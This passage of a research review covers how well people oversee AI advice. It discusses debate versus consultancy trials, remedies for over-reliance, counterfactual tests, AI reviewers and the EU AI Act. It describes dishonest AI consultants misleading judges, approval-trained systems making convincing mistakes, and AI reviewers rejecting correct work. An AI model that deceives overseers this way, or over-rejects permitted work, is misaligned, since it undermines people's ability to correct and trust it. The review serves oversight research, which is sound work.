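| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | Not applicable |
| The judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | Not applicable |
| The judge misread the text or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a wrong intuition | 3% | 5% |
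| The honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| The honest side didn't answer its opponent properly | Not applicable | 26% |

Most of these judges lacked evidence. Only the second row of the table looks much like judges being charmed, and it covers about one in seven consultancy errors. Michael and colleagues had a separate category for judges won over by rhetoric and style, which applied to 8% of errors under each protocol. Their percentages imply about 25 errors per protocol, so 8% is two cases.

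Many of the misled judges in consultancies did object and ask for evidence on the other side, but the consultant quoted selectively and left out the damaging passages. If a consultant produced no evidence, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. BCG's management consultants had the same difficulty as these judges when they challenged GPT-4.

The classification may undercount charm, though, because a researcher with the story open can easily see that a quotation was missing, but can't see that a smooth account made the judge stop wondering. Nobody asked judges to list their objections or measured how absorbed they were. In about half of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person only read the transcript and decided, so we can't tell from the failure to extract evidence in those cases how ready that person was to argue.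 The two explanations also overlap, because a story can hide evidence by giving the reader no reason to ask for it, as the grant story does.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of form more directly by giving an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding prose to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The prose added claims as well as style, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of style, and people might not react as GPT-4-Turbo did. But of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

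### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about an obscure science-fiction story, but overseers often have opinions about the cases they review. They may favour information that agrees with those opinions, a tendency called confirmation bias.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each person gave an answer, discussed the claim for three rounds with one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate), and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

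Debate's advantage was about 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance. The mainstream group's larger gap came mainly from consultants talking people out of correct answers. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one still held it at the end only 40% of the time. This is the opposite of what confirmation bias would predict, and suggests that having the correct general view of a subject gives little protection against a fluent argument about a detail.

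Adding up Rahman and colleagues' figures shows that judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. That gives a *d′* of about 0.67 and a *c* of −0.66, so they discriminated poorly and leaned heavily towards acceptance. Removing this bias without improving discrimination would have raised their accuracy only from 60% to 63%. Debate must therefore have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as making them less willing to agree. However, the groups were not identical, since the average numbers of sessions per person imply 68 people in consultancy but only about 51 in debate.

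In a trial from October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people each judge one claim about a scientific or technological development, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing. They chose ten developments that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

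A statistically significant rise after debate and a non-significant change after consultancy don't show that debate did better. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80. Their final scores, 53 out of 92 and 39 out of 80, could easily differ this much by chance. The debate group also started unusually low, which left it more room to improve. Another group that read debates before discussing them went from 52% to 63%, which makes the benefit of debate more believable. The discussions added nothing, but combining people's separate verdicts by vote gave somewhat better results.

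The table shows the final accuracy of human judges in the four studies.

| Study | Who argued | Subject | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Stories the judge couldn't read | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Stories the judge couldn't read | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Contested claims about COVID-19 | 60% | 70% |
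| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unfamiliar science and technology | 49% | 58% |

Although the gap in accuracy is strikingly steady across tasks, overall accuracy was much higher where debaters could settle a question by quoting text that the software had verified. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the quotations may not fully explain the difference.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

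The researchers in these studies arranged for consultants to be right about half the time, so someone who believed every consultant would also be right about half the time. A working AI system is usually right far more often, so believing it is a much better policy than the experiments suggest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement in part of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and concede that it is probably a weak baseline.

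In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in about 60% of consultancies with a dishonest consultant. They were right in 74% overall, so they must have been right in about 88% of those with an honest one. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and judges behave as they did in the experiment.

| | Accept everything | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
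| Right answers rejected, of 900 | 0 | 108 | 144 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 900 | 852 | 840 |

Debate is more accurate than consultancy only until the consultant is right about 86% of the time, and with a system this good, a judge who accepts every answer is more accurate than a judge using either protocol. The critics are therefore right about accuracy. But debate still lets through 16 errors where consultancy lets through 40, although it rejects 36 more right answers. Whether debate is better overall depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Defenders of an even split between right and wrong advice can also argue that it gives researchers more errors to study, since a system that is right nine times in ten would require five times as many sessions to produce the same number.

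Kenton and colleagues tested a fairer version, called open consultancy, with AI models as judges. The adviser argues for the answer it chooses, and it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but accepted fewer of the right ones, which is the same trade-off as in the table. Overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and on reading tasks it was worse.

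They also compared debate with having the AI judges answer the questions on their own. On questions where they could see everything the debaters could, debate gave the judges little or no advantage.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the best reply to the objection so far, again with AI judges. In this version, no model has to argue against its own judgment. One model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argues for its solution, and in debate a second model says whether it agrees and why. In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding this critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of right ones it rejected. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions.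 Debate can therefore keep its advantage when the adviser argues for its own solution, provided that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors.

The table above also relies on the assumption that judges behave the same way when they know the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people who did know this. Each participant answered four hard questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a debate without rebuttals.

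Participants finished with 71% accuracy, below the model's own 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong and moved less towards the model's answer overall. So the benefit may have come from making people trust the model less in general, which helps when it is wrong but hurts when it is right.

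People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer when they questioned it. In another 40, they got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. So questioning the model that gave an explanation can work, at least when its answers are inconsistent. Checking other sources doesn't always help. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

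Fabien Roger, who introduced open consultancy in 2024, argues that debate should be compared with a stronger adviser, one that has first been rewarded in training for convincing the judge. Such an adviser would be more like the systems Wen and colleagues studied, whose training on approval made their mistakes more convincing. None of the human trials in the table used an adviser trained this way.

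### A missing objection or a rival story

Debate could help an overseer in two ways. The opponent might raise objections that the overseer hadn't thought of, restoring the counterarguing that stories are thought to suppress. Or the opponent might give the overseer a second account to believe, so that the first is no longer accepted just because it is the only one. Experiments with mock juries suggest that the second effect is real, since the prosecution's story convinced fewer people when the defence's evidence was also in story order.

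Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came close to separating the two. They trained small language models to argue about the same kind of stories, which the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not see. They also added protocols between consultancy and debate.

| What the judge reads before deciding | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
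| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two judgements averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side sees and answers the other's opening | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate appeared before either side had seen the other's argument. Judges were as accurate in debates without a rebuttal round as in debates with one. Arnesen et al. conclude that refutation did little and that the judge benefited mostly from comparing the evidence for each answer. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. likewise found that extra rounds did not make AI judges more accurate.

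This counts against the mechanism Irving and his co-authors had in mind, but the models in Arnesen and colleagues' study were small and may just have been bad at refuting each other. Human judges might also make more use of a good rebuttal. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a quarter of the errors occurred when the judge stopped after the first round, before anyone could reply to a lie. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a similar share of errors involved an honest debater who failed to answer the opponent. Both findings suggest that better refutation would have prevented some errors. A direct test would give one group of people a debate and another group two separate one-sided cases, but none of the human trials described here did that.

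Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that the back-and-forth added nothing measurable. That result fits more easily with the idea of restored counterarguing, because their critic reads the proposed solution before responding. A judge may need only one specific objection, such as an input that makes the program fail.

In the two pairs of models where debate didn't help, the same study found that the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. It treated the critic's disagreement as another witness's opinion and summed up what each side had said. People might do the same. An officer who would otherwise have opened the budget notes might read that a second system disputes the shortage of money, and then just decide which system sounds more sensible.

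Carro and colleagues came closest to setting two whole accounts against each other by requiring each debater to argue from a consistent general position. For example, in a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one side had to argue as if supersonic airliners had never existed. Some judges then answered a different question on the same subject, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had accepted the true account should have answered this correctly too. These judges were right 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

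None of these experiments varied whether the arguments took story form, and a consistent position is not in itself a story. The reading tasks were about stories, but the debaters argued over them using quotations. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the persuasive methods in their transcripts, citing conflicting evidence was the most common and telling stories was rare. The results therefore show what happens when an overseer hears one side or two, but not whether a story-shaped case would be harder to resist under either protocol.

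Khan and colleagues do warn that stories could matter in one situation, where debaters can't prove that their quotations are real. A dishonest debater could then invent an alternative narrative in which its answer was right, and a judge without the text couldn't tell. Two systems could likewise give coherent accounts of the workshop, one describing an organisation in decline and the other a prudent charity with outside backing. A judge would need the note in the budget to decide between them.

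That suggests a test of how debate works. Officers would get the false story about the workshop, and the opponent would reply either with the note alone or with a complete rival story that includes it. If debate works by supplying objections, the note alone should be enough to change officers' minds. If it works by giving them a rival account, officers who see only the note will often go on believing the false story, as people tend to when they have no alternative.

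## Tests of ways to protect the overseer's judgement

Having a second AI system argue the other side can help protect an overseer's judgement, but it takes a lot of resources. Methods that need fewer resources change the explanation, the steps the overseer follows or the reward for a right decision. Most of the methods tested reduce over-reliance, but several also make people reject more good advice. The clearest gain in telling right advice from wrong came when people were paid for correct answers and told after each answer whether it was right, but few overseers work under those conditions.

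The methods work at different points between the overseer reading a story and accepting an error. Rewriting the explanation may help the overseer think of more objections, while a warning, a pause or a bonus may prompt an overseer who has doubts to check. Testing the AI system directly, or having another AI review its output, could catch errors that the overseer never questions.

### Changing the text to prompt objections

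An office could withhold the AI's reasons. If the screen shows only "Reject", a false account of the workshop's finances can't mislead the grant officer. MIT Solve's screeners did at least as well without rationales, but lay people judging moles gained less from correct advice when it came without a written explanation. Without reasons, an officer also has no specific claim to check and can only review the whole application.

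Another option is to keep the reasons but split them into separate claims, each with a reference to the page that supports it. In the grant case, the reference for the £6,000 claim would point the officer to the budget, where they might see the note about the charity. The claim that the committee was short of money would have no page to cite, which would give the officer a reason to doubt it. Khan and colleagues' results support this approach indirectly, because adding arguments to quotations made their AI judge less accurate. Checking the references takes time. If each one takes 30 seconds to look up, three references in each of 60 files take an hour and a half. An officer who doesn't look them up may still find them reassuring.

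The system can also give reasons against its own answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered, saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence, answered again and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

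Some participants saw one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance was 10–23% lower and accuracy was 8–20% higher than among participants who never saw such reasons. Showing the reasons every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, showing them every time left trusting participants worse off than showing none.

These results are promising but may not hold up. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the counter-reasons could themselves have changed people's trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not have been comparable. Srinivasan and Thomason also couldn't predict trust accurately from people's behavior, so a working system would have to keep asking people how much they trusted it. For the grant officer, "the salary may have another source of funding" would be a good counter-reason, because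 the officer would know where to look. "Circumstances may change" would be useless, and the jury research suggests that a weak objection can even strengthen the original case.

### Contrasting the AI's answer with the likely human one

An explanation that lists everything in favour of the AI's answer may not address what the reader was thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts what most people would choose and explains only where the AI's choice differs. Their 628 participants chose which of seven exercises would best suit fictional people. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, the system noted that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that pilates does more for flexibility.

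Participants who saw these contrasts learned more. In a later test without AI, they chose the best exercise 47% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had practised without AI (all adjusted for earlier performance). But the contrasts didn't protect them from the AI's mistakes, as people followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation.

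The trial was a hard test of protecting people's judgement. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that most people would wrongly choose and contrasted it with the next most popular wrong answer, so its explanation never gave reasons to choose the right one. On those questions, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

A contrast can help an overseer only if it covers the objection that matters. If the system missed the note about the charity, the comparison would omit it too. The gain in skill might still protect overseers later, since people who know more about a task should catch more errors in it. But Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only at the end of the session.

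### Answering before seeing the AI

An officer who reads the application and decides before opening the system's explanation already has a view to weigh the story against. In the dermatology experiments, both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues found no such benefit. They randomly assigned some participants to choose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion and an explanation contrasting it with their own choice. These people followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions, almost the same share as those who saw the suggestion and a contrasting explanation from the start. They also felt less competent and less free to choose. So answering first lowers morale as well as taking time, and its benefit varies between tasks.

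Forming a view before reading the AI system's advice could take a lot of time. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of 60 files needs ten hours before reading any advice, and the system was meant largely to save that work. An office could reduce the time by asking for a first answer only on a random sample of files, or only on those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Warnings, uncertainty marks and pauses

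*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common.

One group read the advice with a fixed warning that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw red or pink highlighting on words that the model had given a low probability as it wrote. A third got reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, and had to work out the answer themselves. The control group saw an ordinary recommendation with an explanation.

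The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The values of *d′* are calculated from the percentages.

| Advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | *d′* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

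The control group had also answered first, yet still followed more than half of the bad advice. The warning worked best, because people followed less of the bad advice without following less of the good advice. Highlighting and unstated answers reduced over-reliance further, but people also seemed to refuse more good advice. That increase could be due to chance. Each group had only about 100 people, who each answered two logic questions, so the differences between the three methods are uncertain.

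The warning's advantage didn't clearly carry over to the jars, where no method reliably improved the balance between following good and bad advice. Leaving the answer unstated had the largest effects there. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following it, this method reduced the share of bad advice people followed from 85% to 57%, but also reduced the share of good advice they followed from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate.

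The one-sentence warning worked surprisingly well on the logic questions, given that participants couldn't verify anything. Bo and colleagues had asked them not to use outside sources, so the warning must have changed how they thought about the advice without leading them to open a document and check. Participants also saw the warning at most four times, while an officer would see it 60 times in a single batch of files. Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore warnings that never change.

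Highlighting has a different weakness because it marks words that were hard for the model to predict, which aren't always the claims likely to be false. In the grant story, a model might give "by now short of money" a high probability because the phrase is so ordinary, while an unusual but correct name would appear in red.

A forced pause is simpler. Whenever participants' trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason made some of them wait ten seconds with the advice in front of them before giving a final answer. This reduced over-reliance on the science questions and improved accuracy. Showing people with low trust an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the advice appeared didn't help them make better use of it. The forced pause would add at most ten minutes to a batch of 60 files, which makes it one of the least time-consuming methods, but ten seconds is too short to open an application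 and find a note on its last page.

### Time and money

People may also fail to check an AI system's answer because they gain nothing by checking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. In three experiments, people answered short puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, and they could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong.

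In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. The time limit made people less accurate, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%). Longer deadlines alone may therefore do little to protect the judgement of an overseer who has no other reason to check the AI's answers.

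Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. The table shows what people did when they consulted the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
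| *d′*, calculated from these rates | 0.31 | 1.22 |

People given bonuses and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the others did, and fewer right ones. Here the overseers became better at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious. One reason is that they were working harder on the puzzles. When given a puzzle without the chatbot, 64% of them got it right, compared with 42% of the others.

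Bonuses and feedback still didn't fully protect people's judgement. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had both were right 46% of the time, compared with 64% without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters because an office can pay a bonus but usually can't tell an officer, minutes after a rejection, whether the workshop's courses would have run. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues) also argues that people rely too much on AI partly because of how their work is rewarded.

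### Rare errors make vigilance expensive

Bonuses become harder to afford as AI systems improve. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes an economic argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can't see how carefully someone reviews each case, so it has to reward results. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets nearly the same results as one who checks.

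A simplified calculation shows why this gets expensive. Suppose checking a file costs the reviewer effort worth *e*, the AI is wrong with probability *q*, and checking always reveals an error. The employer pays a bonus *b* for each right decision. Someone who never checks earns (1 − *q*)*b* per file on average, and someone who always checks earns *b* − *e*. Checking pays only if

$$b \ge \frac{e}{q}$$

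If the effort of checking a file is worth £1, the bonus has to be at least £5 when the AI is wrong on one file in five, and at least £100 when it is wrong on one in a hundred. The employer pays the bonus for every right decision, so reviewing 1,000 files would cost £5,000 and catch 200 errors in the first case, and cost £100,000 and catch 10 errors in the second.

Paying only for errors caught would reduce the second bill to £1,000. But the employer would need to know which of the reviewer's objections were right, and reviewers would gain by objecting to everything unless the employer penalised wrong objections. The employer could also plant known errors among the real recommendations. This would raise the error rate that reviewers face and give them the quick feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had, but someone would have to remove the planted errors before they reached an applicant.

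Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They also recommend systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know when to look closely. A grant office might learn, for instance, that its system often misreads shared salaries, and check those budgets every time. A good story makes this harder if it sounds as confident in the cases the system handles badly as in those it handles well.

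### People who would rather not know

Rewards can also discourage people from looking at an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and divided a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see an AI system's prediction of how risky each borrower was, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of the prediction.

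Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might mention race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the information about race and gender. Chan concludes that people were avoiding evidence of discrimination that might have obliged them to give up money.

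If a grant system had marked the workshop down for its postcode, an officer under pressure to finish the files might prefer not to find out, since a story about a departed coordinator is much more comfortable to read. Offering explanations only on request would then fail when a faithful explanation mattered most.

Chan's second experiment suggests that people also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. An AI system had labelled a loan high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap would be unreliable. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. They offered more, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter took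 them through the reasoning.

An officer who has read the note about the charity has likewise just learned something that could overturn the recommendation, and should now ask whether the low salary figure led to the recommendation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people tend to overlook this, so a checklist might need to include the question "Do you know something about this case that the system may have missed?"

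### Testing whether the explanation predicts the AI

All these methods depend on how someone responds to a text. An office can also test the AI system by running it again on an altered application, which researchers call a counterfactual. If the story about the workshop is faithful, raising the salary budget to £24,000 should make the system more favourable, and changing the postcode should make no difference.

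Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such tests for language models. Their system works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts.
2. An AI investigator picks out an unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation.

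In one case, Google's model Gemma described a short piece of computer code and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the wrong range for the random numbers the code produced. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range but didn't work as one. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, which is strong evidence that the names had caused it.

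An investigation costs about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. An office could easily afford this for disputed cases, and probably for every case. The test measures what the system does, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict if a given edit would change another model's behaviour, which would avoid the need to run the edited case. The models made predictions with and without tools that read the other model's internal activity, and none of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training them to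 explain their behaviour in prose had mixed results. For now, running the edited case is safer than asking a system what it would have done.

Even a perfect test of faithfulness can miss a wrong decision. If the grant system approves the workshop once the budget shows £24,000, the low figure was its real reason for the rejection, but the rejection was still wrong. To expose that mistake, someone would have to state the charity's payment more prominently and see whether the recommendation changed, but anyone who thought to do that would already know about the note. Counterfactual tests are most useful for finding reasons that the explanation hides, such as the postcode.

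### Handing the review to another AI

If people won't check every file, a second AI system can do it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that AI reviewers caught nearly every error, but that a more detailed account of the first system's work made some of them reject far more correct recommendations.

Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The wrong recommendation was an expensive restaurant, and the evidence included a customer's complaint about an $80 meal for two. The reviewers always had the evidence that exposed the error and were instructed to check claims against it.

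Only the displayed account of the first system's work and the labels on the evidence varied. Some reviewers saw no account, and others saw a four-step summary or a longer walkthrough of each requirement. The fullest version added the claim "I specifically re-examined the budget evidence", although budget was the requirement that the wrong recommendation failed. The table combines the five models' results for cases where the evidence didn't identify the restaurant it was about.

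| Account of the first system's work | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Walkthrough with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The reviewers' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones stayed about the same (*d′* was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the fullest), but they set a higher threshold for acceptance. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed walkthrough is worthwhile only if missing an error does about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right recommendation. Most working systems are right more than half the time. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations were right, then at the same rates reviewers would reject about 189 more right recommendations and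 catch one or two more errors.

Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described helped a great deal. The share of wrong rejections in which the reviewer cited being unable to tell which restaurant the evidence was about fell from about 60% to zero. For the most suspicious model, wrong rejections under the fullest account fell from 96% to 65%. But three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met. The other two, both versions of Claude Opus, changed little.

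An office that uses an AI reviewer should show it the recommendation and labelled evidence, without a long account of how diligent the first system was. The office should also test any reviewer on recommendations known to be right, because a reviewer that catches every error may also be rejecting most of the good work. Confidence scores may not reveal this, since the most suspicious model reported average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

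Chen and colleagues do not show what happens when an error is hard to find. Their evidence was short and always included the damaging review, while the note about the charity is on the last page of a long application. An AI reviewer given the whole file might find the note, but one given only the first system's story and a few extracts would have the same difficulty as the human officer.

### Which remedies have faced a story

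None of these trials tested a way to protect human overseers from a story-shaped explanation. The step-by-step accounts in Chen and colleagues' audit come closest, since they have an agent, events in order and an outcome. But they describe how the AI did its work, with few causes linking the steps, and only AI systems read them. The benefit of every remedy for story-shaped explanations is therefore inferred. Theories of why stories persuade suggest which inferences are safest.

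| Remedy | What the trials used | Likely effect against a story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding the reasons | Prose rationales | Should hold, because it removes the story |
| Separate claims with references | Labelled evidence, read by AI reviewers | Should expose invented causes, if someone looks up the references |
| Reasons against the answer | One or two short caveats | May be weaker, because a caveat doesn't supply a rival account |
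| Answering first | Short AI explanations | May be stronger, because the officer already has an account of the case |
| A warning or pause | Short AI explanations | Uncertain, because an absorbed reader may ignore the warning |
| Bonuses and feedback | Chatbot answers to puzzles | Weaker if personal stakes matter little to absorbed readers, as Slater and Rouner argue |
| Counterfactual tests | Language models' answers to ordinary prompts | Should hold, because the test doesn't depend on what a reader believes |

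A fair trial of any of these remedies would need four groups. All would see the same reasons, presented as either a story or a list, with or without the remedy. If a warning prevented as many errors with the story as with the list, the office could keep its stories and add the warning. If it worked only with the list, the office would have to change the text.

### What the EU AI Act will require

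Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

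These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) dates that law to July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. A system that scores individuals' loan applications is in the first category, but one that ranks grant applications from organisations may not count as high-risk.

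The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, and its requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest. A fixed warning might formally meet that requirement even after overseers had stopped noticing the warning.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems a separate right to ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The new dates cover a different chapter, but Article 86 will probably have little effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. It could become a useful check on false stories, because applicants know things about their own cases that an overseer has to look up. If the workshop's staff read that their committee had run short of money, they could reply the same day that a charity was paying the salary.
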